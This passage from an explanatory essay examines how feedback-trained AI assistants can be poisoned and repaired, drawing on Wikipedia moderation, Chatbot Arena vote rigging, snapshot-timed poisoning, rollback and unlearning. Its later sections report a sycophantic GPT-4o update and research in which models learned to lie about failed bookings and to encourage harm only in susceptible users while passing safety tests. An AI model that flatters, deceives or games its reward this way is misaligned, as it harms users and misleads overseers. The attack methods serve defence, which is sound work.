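| "Likely damaging", registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, moderators were about three times as likely to revert an unregistered person's edit as a registered one's, although the two had about the same machine-generated risk score. The flag closed much of the gap because it drew attention to registered editors' edits that moderators had been leaving in place. Reverts also became slightly less controversial. For unregistered editors at the "likely damaging" threshold, the share of reverts that a third editor undid fell from 3.1% to 2.8%.

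The pattern did not hold for every sign of status. Among registered editors, the "maybe damaging" flag raised the revert rate only from 4% to 7.4% for those with a profile page, the more trusted group, but from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without one. So flags can also add to the suspicion that newcomers already face. The design also can't rule out that registered editors' risky-looking edits were better than those of unregistered editors. However, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that ORES was biased against unregistered editors, which would tend to make unregistered editors' edits better than their scores suggested.

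A developer who spends less effort checking high-tier feedback would make the same mistake as the moderators, and anyone who owned a high-tier account could profit from it. Scrutiny should increase with an account's influence, because a false rating from a trusted account does more damage.

### Accounts raised for the purpose

On Wikipedia, a sockpuppet is an extra account that someone runs secretly. In 2015, volunteers blocked 381 sockpuppets in a network known as Orangemoody, which had charged businesses for creating and protecting articles about them.

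In 2025, a Wikipedia editor proposed raising the waiting period for extended confirmed status from 30 to 90 days and offered figures on the accounts that qualify quickly. About 13% of all extended-confirmed accounts are eventually blocked, compared with more than a third of those that qualify at the end of their first month. Many of those blocked accounts belong to people Wikipedia had already banned. Most honest editors take much longer to qualify, with a median of about a year, so the longer wait would have affected few of them.

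Speed is therefore a useful warning sign, but about 90% of the blocked accounts had not rushed, and nearly two-thirds of the accounts that did rush were never blocked. Most participants opposed the change. Several argued that anyone prepared to make 500 edits and wait a month would also wait three, so the rule would bring only 60 days of relief. RoySmith, one of the few editors with access to technical data on accounts, wrote that determined operators create accounts in bulk and often store them for years. He also quoted an advertisement from somebody who wanted to buy an extended-confirmed account with a clean history. Another editor pointed out that the advertisement proves there is demand, but not that anyone sold an account.

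A longer wait could even help the attacker. The Wikimedia Foundation normally keeps the records that link accounts through their internet addresses for only 90 days. If a banned person had to wait that long before using a new account, the evidence connecting it to the old one could be gone. An assistant's developer would face the same conflict between protecting users' privacy and recognising a returning attacker, and should at least make the waiting period shorter than the time it keeps such records.

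Wikipedia's requests for comment also include a proposal by RoySmith to reset an account's status after long inactivity, so that a stored or stolen account would have to earn its rights again. This would work well for AI assistants too, but it would not stop someone who took over an account in daily use, as the email spammers did, because the account's real history would already satisfy any waiting period.

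### AI makes patience cheaper

Until recently, ageing an account convincingly took human work. Someone had to make the 500 edits or write a script for them, and scripted edits tend to look alike. Language models can now produce varied, sensible activity. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, University of Zurich researchers had AI-run accounts post more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its members. Some readers gave these accounts the forum's award for changing a person's mind, a form of reputation meant for people.

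The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that edits by accounts blocked for using language models were doubling about every 100 days, which would be about a twelvefold rise in a year if it continued. Many of these accounts probably belonged to sincere people who pasted in a chatbot's text, and the count may have grown partly because editors became better at noticing such text. The figure also doesn't show how many accounts had the same owner. Still, the growth makes activity a weaker sign of human effort than it was when Wikipedia set its thresholds.

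Such a record is particularly easy to build with an assistant. A program that asks for a recipe, thanks the assistant and rates the answer fairly produces the same data as a person. Nobody else is in the conversation, whereas on Wikipedia other people see the edits and may object to them.

### How many votes does an attacker need?

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found, in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, that roughly a thousand anonymous votes could move a chosen model up or down the ranking. The attacker first had to identify which model wrote each answer, and could do so with more than 95% accuracy. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* describes an attack that needed only hundreds of votes. It also used votes between two other models, which shift the target's position because the site calculates all the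 ratings together.

An attacker who poisons an assistant's feedback already knows which assistant is answering, so they don't have to guess. But a vote changes a public score directly, while a rating changes an assistant's answers only through training, so we can't use the number of votes needed to change a score to estimate how many ratings it would take to change a model.

The site already had rate limits, protection against bots and some detection of malicious users. Working with its developers, the researchers proposed adding a login and a test to tell people from programs, and concluded that the measures together would substantially increase the cost of an attack. The login matters most in combination with the rate limit, because without accounts an attacker can get around a limit by changing internet addresses. With a login, the attacker has to pay for accounts. If each account could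 cast ten votes a day, a thousand votes would take 100 accounts one day, or one account 100 days.

### The price of 100 trusted accounts

Suppose the supplement company from the allergy example wants 100 accounts with full weight. Assume opening an account costs $1, mostly for a phone number, and a language model can hold an ordinary conversation with the assistant for 2 cents. These prices are illustrative, and changing them would affect the totals more than the comparison between rules. In the last two rows, the developer removes a third of the accounts before they reach full weight, so the company has to open 150.

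| Requirement for full weight | Accounts opened | Cost | First delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $100 | None |
| 30 days since registration | 100 | $100 | 30 days |
| 30 days since first use, 50 conversations | 100 | $200 | 30 days |
| The same, with a third removed | 150 | $300 | 30 days |
| The same, with a $20 monthly subscription | 150 | $3,300 | 30 days |

A waiting period on its own delays the company but costs it no money. The company has to wait only once, because it can open a new set of accounts every month and always have one ready. Requiring activity adds little expense now that software can supply it. If the company instead paid people $5 an hour for the 5,000 conversations in the third row, at two minutes each, they would cost about $830 rather than $100.

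The delay is still useful against people who act on impulse. Tay's attackers needed less than a day, and few of them would have come back a month later to continue. The delay also gives the developer's staff 30 days, or 144 updates on a five-hour training cycle, to notice a batch of accounts that opened together and behave alike. And an attacker who loses 100 accounts in a failed campaign can't replace them right away without older accounts in reserve.

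Requiring payment raises the cost of an attack more than requiring a wait does. The tier would screen out pranksters but not attackers with a budget, since $3,300 would not deter a company that expected to sell a few hundred extra bottles.

Those who remain could then have more influence than before. In the original example, the company submitted 100 ratings and honest people submitted 40, so the company's share was 71%. If all 100 came from new accounts with no weight, the tier would stop the attack. But if the company had aged its accounts and 15 of the 40 honest people were new, its share would rise to 80%. An editor in the Wikipedia debate similarly argued that a high share of sockpuppets among newly qualified accounts might mean the barrier was already too high, because only experienced or paid people bothered to get over it.

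The developer could make the same accounts much less useful by choosing raters at random, as Slashdot does with moderators. It could ask 20 randomly chosen eligible accounts to judge an answer about the supplement, instead of counting whoever rates it. If the company owned 100 of 100,000 eligible accounts, the panel would have only a 2% chance of including even one of them. To make up half of such panels on average, the company would need 100,000 accounts of its own, which would cost $3.3 million at the $33 per usable account in the last row of the table.

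The colluders would be more eager than other people to reply to a panel, but even if all of them answered and only one honest user in ten did, they would supply just 1% of the replies. A bigger problem is that 20 random users probably know nothing about a rare allergy, so panels work better for claims that an ordinary person can look up than for specialist corrections. The developer would also need permission to show the panel an answer from somebody else's conversation, or would have to write a similar question itself.

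### Whose preferences would the model learn?

Any tier also changes which honest users the model learns from. Suppose new users give 60% of all ratings and prefer step-by-step explanations, while long-standing users give the other 40% and prefer short answers. If a new user's rating has a weight of 0.2 and a long-standing user's has a weight of 1, the newcomers' share of the total falls to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6+1\times 0.4}\approx 23\%$$

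and training favours the short answers that most people did not want. New users who find them confusing may leave before their ratings count, which would make the remaining feedback look even more favourable to short answers.

The developer could scale up the newcomers' ratings until they made up 60% again, but this would also restore the influence of every new account an attacker opened. Weights based on account age alone cannot represent newcomers in full while ignoring an attacker who looks exactly like one.

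Other requirements for earning trust bring other biases. Charging for trust would give more influence to people who can pay. Rewarding a long record favours heavy users, who on a coding assistant may be professional programmers rather than students.

The loss would be smaller if the developer used tiers only where attackers have the most to gain. Feedback about length, tone or layout could count equally for everyone, since few people would pay to manipulate these. Feedback about facts, products, politics or security could require an established account or a check by someone else. The two kinds are not always easy to separate, because a preference for a warmer tone can be harmless in a cover letter but valuable to a political campaign when the assistant is writing about a candidate. New users would also still need a way to correct errors about dangerous products before the 30 days were up.

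## Review feedback first, or undo the damage later?

Attackers with enough patience or money can get past a trust tier, so a developer also has to decide when to check the feedback that the tier lets through. The developer can keep each item out of training until someone has reviewed it, which works only if reviewers can recognise bad feedback and keep up with the volume. Or the developer can train on feedback straight away and repair the model when something goes wrong, but then someone has to notice the damage before it reaches many people, and the repair has to remove all of it.

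Wikipedia has long used both policies. Most language editions publish edits immediately and repair any damage later, while some hold newcomers' edits for approval.

### How many readers see a bad edit?

A falsehood on a page that nobody opens does little harm, however long it lasts, so in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) estimated how often readers opened a page while it was damaged. They combined English Wikipedia's edit history from September 2002 to October 2006 with traffic data. They counted a version as damaged if an editor later restored an earlier one and the edit comment indicated that the edit repaired vandalism. Three people checked a sample of reverted versions by hand, and compared with their judgments, the rule had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.62.

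Of about 51 billion page views, 188 million (0.37%) showed a damaged page. The rate rose to 0.67% by the last month of the study. Editors repaired 42% of the 2.1 million incidents within about one view, so those had almost no effect on readers. But 11% lasted more than 100 views, and nearly 16,000 incidents lasted more than 1,000.

Wikipedia editors did not always repair popular pages quickly. In early 2006 someone deleted the whole text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours, while readers opened it about 120,000 times. Editors changed the article only about once every 19 days, although it was Google's top result for the word. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people read a page and how often they edited it. An assistant could have the same problem with questions that many people ask but few give feedback on.

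Fast repairs also did little good when vandals kept coming back. In October 2006, more than a tenth of the 3.1 million views of the article "Wiki" showed damage, although editors fixed most of it within minutes or hours. Other repairs were incomplete. When a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin, someone removed the false text the next day but did not restore the original, which stayed missing for about three months.

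These figures leave out damage that nobody had repaired by the end of the study. They are probably least reliable for misinformation, because the three judges agreed on it less often than on any other named kind of damage. Misinformation made up about 20% of the incidents in a hand-checked sample.

Software now does much of the repair work on Wikipedia. One such program, ClueBot NG, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker found that the overall time to revert almost doubled during these outages, but other editors eventually undid the bad edits. If an assistant's detector failed, nobody would be there to catch the bad feedback unless the developer's staff were also reading it.

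Bots seem to matter less for problems that require judgement. Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues (2025), in *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems*, studied how long Wikipedia's editors took to resolve 4,473 quality problems after they were detected. The number of bots editing the article had no effect. Editors resolved problems sooner when more people worked on the article, whether or not those people had edited it before, and later when editors cited policies to justify their edits. The citations may not have caused the delay, since editors probably cite policies more often in disputes that are already difficult. For a developer, the result suggests that software can remove crude abuse quickly, but that settling a disputed correction will take as long as finding people who can judge it.

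### Holding edits until someone approves them

German Wikipedia introduced Flagged Revisions in 2008 so that readers would see only versions that a trusted editor had checked. Edits by trusted editors appear at once. Edits by new and unregistered users go into a queue, and most readers keep seeing the last approved version. A reviewer can approve, improve or revert the new edit. German Wikipedia automatically trusts accounts with at least 300 edits and at least 30 edit comments.

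Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, measured what happened on 17 language editions in the year before and the year after each adopted the system. For each outcome they fitted

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_w t+\beta_1F+\beta_2Ft+\varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the monthly figure on wiki $w$, in standard deviations for that wiki, and $t$ is the month. $F$ is 0 before the system started and 1 afterwards. The term $\beta_w$ allows each wiki its own trend, $\beta_1$ is the sudden change when the system started, $\beta_2$ is any later change in the trend, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The table gives $\beta_1$.

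| Editors | Rejected edits that the public could see | All rejected edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.63 |
| Registered, first edit | −1.76 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Registered, returning | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.32 |

The public saw far fewer bad edits, but the system nearly guarantees this because reviewers reverted newcomers' bad edits before publication. The more informative result is that newcomers' edits did not improve. The share of edits that editors rejected hardly changed, so reviewers still had about as many bad edits to handle.

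The system also did less harm than its critics had feared. Unregistered people may have edited less, but the evidence is weaker than for the drop in visible damage. The effect on whether newcomers returned was very small. Among registered newcomers whose first edits never appeared, the estimated return rate was 67% before the change and fell by about 2%. Tran and colleagues could have missed moderate effects, because their study had an 80% chance of detecting a sudden change only if it was at least 0.4 standard deviations. They also counted a plausible falsehood as a good edit if nobody rejected it, as in the tests of vandalism detectors.

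### Why Wikipedia's editors lost enthusiasm

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wanted every language edition to use Flagged Revisions, and 25 eventually did. But in 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing it on new wikis. For *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (2024), Tran, Take and colleagues analysed 67 documents and interviewed seven people to find out why support had faded.

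Some editors disliked the hierarchy that the system created between reviewers and everyone else. Others disagreed about what a reviewer should check. Obvious vandalism is easy to reject, but one editor asked whether a reviewer had to look up an offline book cited for a damaging claim about a living person. The software was also hard to maintain, and by the time of the interviews only one person was looking after it.

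Backlogs were a more basic problem. Tran and colleagues collected figures on how long pages with unreviewed edits had been waiting.

| Language edition | Median wait | Wait exceeded by the slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Polish | 2 hours | 43 hours |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Albanian | 2 days | 173 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 31 days |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 170 days |

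German Wikipedia had nearly 20,000 reviewers, about eight times as many as the Russian edition. Even a small shortage of reviewers can cause long waits. If a developer receives 10,000 items a day that need approval and staff can review 9,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. After 30 days, a new item waits more than three days, and an attacker could lengthen the wait by submitting a large number of items.

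A single unreviewed edit can also delay good edits made after it. If a trusted editor improves an article while a newcomer's edit is awaiting review, most readers see neither change until someone reviews the newcomer's edit.

English Wikipedia's editors decided that they could not review edits to every article. In *Explaining the disappointing history of Flagged Revisions*, Bayer and Clayoquot report that English Wikipedia uses a limited version of that system, called Pending Changes, on about 0.06% of articles, whereas German Wikipedia uses the full system on nearly all of them. They criticise the 2024 study for implying that the extra work for experienced editors is a solvable technical problem without suggesting a solution.

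An assistant's users would probably mind the delay less than Wikipedia's newcomers do, but each item would take longer to review.

### When training comes before the revert

A Wikipedia edit that editors soon revert can still do lasting damage if someone copies the page first. Many developers train models on snapshots, complete copies of Wikipedia that the site publishes at regular intervals. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit this.

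English Wikipedia begins a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copy the articles in a fixed order, which takes nearly a day in total. Wikipedia publishes the starting time, and the programs run at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when they will reach article $i$:

$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_i^{\text{prev}}-t_0^{\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the current snapshot, and the terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times for the previous one. Allowing for errors, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could make an edit within about an hour of when an article is copied. About 32% of reverts come more than an hour after the bad edit. The researchers calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits to test this. Blocks and limits on editing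 speed would lower the figures, while repeated attempts on the same article could raise them.

Once the developer has trained on a batch of feedback, deleting a false rating from the log does not change the model's weights. Suppose staff caught false feedback as quickly as Wikipedia's editors revert bad edits, about half within five minutes, 68% within an hour and 90% within a day. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, 32% of the false ratings that arrived an hour before the cut-off would still be in the batch. Of those that arrived at the start of the cycle, between 10% and 32% would remain. In practice, more would probably get through, because outsiders cannot see the feedback and report what staff miss.

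Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to keep malicious edits out of Wikipedia snapshots. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot in about 90% of cases ($1-2.5/24$). Alternatively, Wikipedia could take the snapshot, wait, and apply corrections before publishing it, but only those from trusted editors, since attackers could otherwise use the wait to remove good material. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

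A holding period like this is a compromise between the two policies. Unlike Flagged Revisions, it does not require anyone to approve each item, because feedback enters training automatically unless someone stops it. It also gives software time to detect patterns that appear only after the first item arrives, such as a dozen accounts praising the same package within a day.

The delay also makes the feedback out of date. Cursor's researchers want each batch to contain reactions to the version they are training, or nearly so. With a 24-hour hold and a five-hour cycle, the feedback would be four or five versions old. A developer could reduce the gap to one version by slowing the cycle to once a day, but the assistant would improve less often.

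### Putting the old model back

A holding period will miss some attacks, and the developer then has to repair the model. The quickest remedy is rollback, which OpenAI used after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Rollback requires a checkpoint from before the attack and a good estimate of when the attack began. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint every five hours and keeping each one for 30 days would take 288 terabytes, which a large company could easily afford.

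The greater drawback of rollback is that it also discards what the assistant learned from honest feedback. If an attack went unnoticed for 30 days, rollback would discard 144 updates, and most of the feedback behind them was probably honest. If staff dated the start of the attack too late, the restored checkpoint would still contain what the assistant learned from the earliest malicious feedback.

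To recover what the assistant learned from honest feedback, the developer can retrain from the clean checkpoint on the logged feedback, leaving out the suspect items. Suppose each update takes two hours of computing. Replaying 144 updates would take 12 days, but if new feedback kept arriving at the old rate of one batch every five hours, the developer would need 20 days to catch up.

Retraining also requires the developer to find the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that defenders can often identify only some of it, and that a model retrained with the remainder still in its data will learn the attack again. If a campaign had sent 1,000 false ratings and staff found 80% of them, 200 would remain, as many as Hillel and colleagues used in their main attack.

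### Can a model unlearn a bad lesson?

Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the result of retraining without its cost. The developer starts with the poisoned model and adjusts its weights to cancel the influence of selected examples. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on the set $F$ of examples to forget:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\sum_{j\in F}\nabla\ell_j(\theta)$$

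For an assistant trained on ratings, this can amount to changing a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down. Write $a=\beta[g(y)-z_0]$ in the compact form of KTO. The loss on an answer marked good is $1-\sigma(a)$, and the loss on the same answer marked bad is $1-\sigma(-a)=\sigma(a)$. Therefore

$$-\ell_{\text{good}}=\ell_{\text{bad}}-1$$

and, since subtracting 1 does not affect training, unlearning the praise has the same effect as training on a complaint. That pushes the model away from the attacker's answer, but not necessarily back to what it would have said without the attack. Too few steps leave some of the bias, while too many could teach the model to avoid a perfectly good product. Nor does the method directly reverse the bad item's effects on what the model learned from later feedback.

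Tests of unlearning on poisoned models have given mixed results. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "unlearning" too loosely, describes 2025 experiments by Pawelczyk and others. Across several kinds of attack and model, unlearning methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour, even when given the complete set of poisoned examples, which a real defender would rarely have.

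*MUBox* (2025) found that success depended on the attack and its setting. Its tests used an image classifier and again assumed that the owner knew which data was poisoned. With falsely labelled images, one method stopped preserving the classifier's accuracy when the number of images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Another method balanced accuracy and forgetting well.

Some results are more hopeful. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for cases in which the defender knows only part of the poison, and it reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) combined detection with unlearning in models that summarise text, and described the approach as practical and effective. But summarising is a much narrower task than answering whatever a user asks, so any leftover bias is easier to detect.

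Unlearning is also poorly suited to continuous training. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning in language models, reports that forgetting is often superficial, and that a small amount of further training on related, harmless data can restore information a model seemed to have lost. Most of this research concerns knowledge that developers wanted to delete, not preferences planted by users, but the same problem could affect an assistant that learns from feedback, because it receives further training every few hours. Its developer would have to repeat tests after later updates to check that a removed preference had not returned.

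Attackers may also try to misuse the repair. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proposes attacks that use malicious unlearning requests to change a model's reasoning and answers. A company could attack an assistant this way by reporting honest complaints about its product as a coordinated campaign. If the developer used gradient ascent to unlearn the complaints, the model would learn to favour the product.

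For now, unlearning looks more useful as a temporary fix than as a replacement for rollback. A developer might use it to weaken a harmful answer while retraining the model, as long as its staff keep testing for that answer.

### Honest feedback from a poisoned model

Removing every false rating would not make the rest of the log safe to reuse. Suppose a clean model names a certain software package in 2% of relevant answers, and the poisoned version names it in 20%. Honest users approve 80% of answers, whichever package they see. In 1,000 rated answers, they would approve 160 that name the package if they used the poisoned version, and 16 if they used the clean one. Deleting the attackers' ratings would leave all 160 approvals in the log.

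The harm depends on which model the developer trains on these ratings. As in the coin-flip calculation, treat each answer as a single choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training names the package, $q$ the share of logged answers that name it, and $h$ the share of ratings that are approvals. At the start of KTO training, with equal weights for good and bad labels, approvals and complaints push equally hard in opposite directions. The average push on the log-odds is then proportional to

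$$(2h-1)\,[\,q(1-p)-(1-q)p\,]=(2h-1)(q-p)$$

When a model learns from reactions to its own answers, $q$ equals $p$ and the pushes cancel. But if the developer restores the clean checkpoint and replays the log, $q$ is 0.20 and $p$ is 0.02. With $h=0.8$, the result is 0.108, so entirely honest feedback moves the clean model back towards the attackers' package.

The developer could correct for this by giving each answer the weight it would have had if the clean model had written the answers. Here, an answer naming the package would count one-tenth as much. This weighting is difficult with real answers because two models can give the same long text enormously different probabilities. A training method that subtracts the average rating from each rating would also avoid the problem in this example.

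Neither correction would help if the poisoned model had changed what users wanted. People who had built a project around the package might sincerely prefer answers that kept using it. The safest rule is to discard all feedback on the affected topic from the affected checkpoints, and reuse feedback on other topics only after checking that the attack did not spread to them.

### A procedure that combines both policies

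A developer could combine a short review period with a gradual release and a quick way to undo updates. The table shows how such a system would handle one day's feedback.

| Day | What happens to Monday's feedback |
|---|---|
| Monday | The log records each item, the account and the checkpoint that wrote the answer |
| Tuesday | Every item waits at least 24 hours while filters look for patterns and staff read what they flag |
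| Wednesday | The developer trains and tests a new checkpoint, and the log records which items went into it |
| Thursday | The new checkpoint answers 5% of users |
| Friday | It answers everyone, if the tests and the trial have found no problem |

On most topics, feedback would enter training after the wait unless a filter or a reviewer stopped it. On a list of sensitive topics, such as medicines and software security, it would stay out until someone approved it. This list has to be short enough for staff to keep up with the reviews, or the developer will end up with backlogs like those of the Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedias.

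Releasing the checkpoint to only 5% of users on the first day limits how many people a bad update can reach, but one day is too short to detect a subtle bias on a less common topic. Suppose users ask 2,000 questions a day about a type of software, so the trial covers 100 of them. The developer would need about 500 answers from the new checkpoint, or five days of the trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recommendations of one package from 2% to 4%. A topic monitor could generate 500 answers to its own test questions within minutes, so the developer should use it before the trial begins. The trial is better at revealing faults that nobody thought to test for, if they are common enough.

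If the developer trains a checkpoint every day, Thursday's will build on Wednesday's while Wednesday's is still being tested. If Wednesday's fails, the developer has to discard both, much as an unreviewed edit on Wikipedia holds up the good edits made after it. Monday's feedback would also be three versions old by the time the developer trained on it. If this harmed learning too much, the developer could train less often.

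Staff should also keep a clean checkpoint that they can deploy at short notice. Release tests can miss an attack, so a sensible choice would be a checkpoint at least 30 days old in which later investigations have found no problem, with the original release model as a further reserve. Staff should practise the switch to make sure the checkpoint still works with the current tools.

Suppose staff discover three weeks later that a dozen accounts have been promoting an unsafe package. They stop training and switch everyone to the clean checkpoint. They use the log to find the first item from those accounts and the checkpoint it went into. If the clean checkpoint is newer than that one, they switch to a checkpoint that predates both. They discard everything the accounts sent, along with all feedback about such packages from the affected checkpoints, and retrain on what remains. The repaired model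 goes through the topic monitor and the 5% trial like any other model.

The main drawback in normal operation is that an ordinary correction takes four days to reach everyone instead of about five hours. For an urgent correction, such as a warning about a dangerous ingredient, staff could verify the complaint and add an instruction to the assistant's prompt the same day.

Restoring the model does not repair programs where people have already installed the unsafe package. Wikipedia usually can't tell who read a false article, but an assistant's developer may still have the conversations in which its model recommended the package, and could warn those users directly.

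## Would slow drift be noticed?

Rollback helps only after someone notices that the model has changed. In slow drift, the change builds up over many updates, each too small to raise an alarm. An attacker could cause this deliberately, but ordinary users could also cause it by rewarding answers they enjoy over answers that help them.

### The update that users liked

Something like the accidental version happened at OpenAI in April 2025, though in one update rather than many. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour more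 agreeable answers.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to please the user. OpenAI's release tests generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched it.

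The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed its system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

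The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured users' approval, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. A larger trial would still have missed the problem, because it would only have measured that approval more precisely. The speed of the change probably helped people notice it, since they could compare the new model with the one they had used a few days earlier. If the same change had arrived in many small steps, users would not have had such a clear comparison.

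Later experiments suggest that many people like this behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to choose it because it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to base their choice on useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and the most sycophantic one 4.47.

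### Manipulating only the users who reward it

A few months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that such training could go much further. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO in repeated rounds. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its answers from the user's point of view, and the researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

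In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip but could not see that the booking tool had failed. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The original model almost never behaved this way in either setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

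The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise them from their background information. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. An overall average would barely reveal this, because even if the assistant went from never harming the susceptible users to always harming them, the share of harmful conversations would rise by only two percentage points. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with susceptible users.

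Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first added standard safety data to the training, which had little effect even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder to detect.

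In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became openly harmful after training only on borderline answers that passed the filter. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave acceptably just because all of its training examples were acceptable.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every simulated user was susceptible. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the model scored about the same as before training.

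These experiments do not show how often this would happen with real people, because language models played the users and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback like this.

There is now some evidence that users favour conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this risk in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In some, Claude confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. But in data from Claude's feedback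 buttons, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to conversations in general.

A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier ones. The share of risky conversations in the feedback data appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, but the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The study shows that real users approve of some answers that may harm them, whereas Williams and colleagues could only simulate that approval. It does not show that ratings caused Claude's behaviour.

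### A year of nightly lessons

Kongsilp's experiments, which involved no attackers, followed models for longer than the other studies did. They covered 127 simulated "lives" of nightly training, most lasting between two weeks and a year. The slower declines in these experiments are a better guide to drift than the collapse of three models after they learned from polite thanks. Those three collapsed overnight, so any developer who tested them the next morning would have noticed.

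For a simulated year, five models judged their own work while seeing the user's comments. Their average shopping score peaked at 52 out of 100 around day six, fell to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from the true outcome of each purchase stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on.

A model can decline even when most of its lessons are correct. With Kongsilp's best filter, only 2% to 10% of the lessons were failed attempts for the four models that avoided an early collapse. Their scores still fell from between 53 and 60 on day 14 to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, an average loss of less than one point a day. These models learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for models that saw the true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

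Over two weeks, the share of failures among a model's lessons predicted its final score well. The rank correlation across 97 runs was $\rho=-0.81$, where $-1$ would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Without the models that learned from true outcomes, it was $-0.61$. Kongsilp points out that the correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The share of bad lessons would still be a useful warning sign for a developer who can check a sample of them, but it would have given little warning of the slow decline after day 14.

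Kongsilp detected the declines by regularly testing each model on the same set of tasks, none of which it had learned from. The customer-service experiment, where 80% of the lessons from users' reactions were failures, also showed why testing on one kind of task may not be enough. The larger models that learned only from true successes improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, a gain within the margin of error, but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which they had never practised. A developer who tested only airline tasks would have missed that decline.

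### Attackers who go slowly

Attackers used slow drift against machine learning long before AI assistants existed. Security researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the story that a frog will not jump out of water that heats slowly enough. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a program that learned what normal network traffic looked like and flagged anything unusual. An attacker who planned to flood the network could first send junk traffic so that the program learned to treat large swings as normal.

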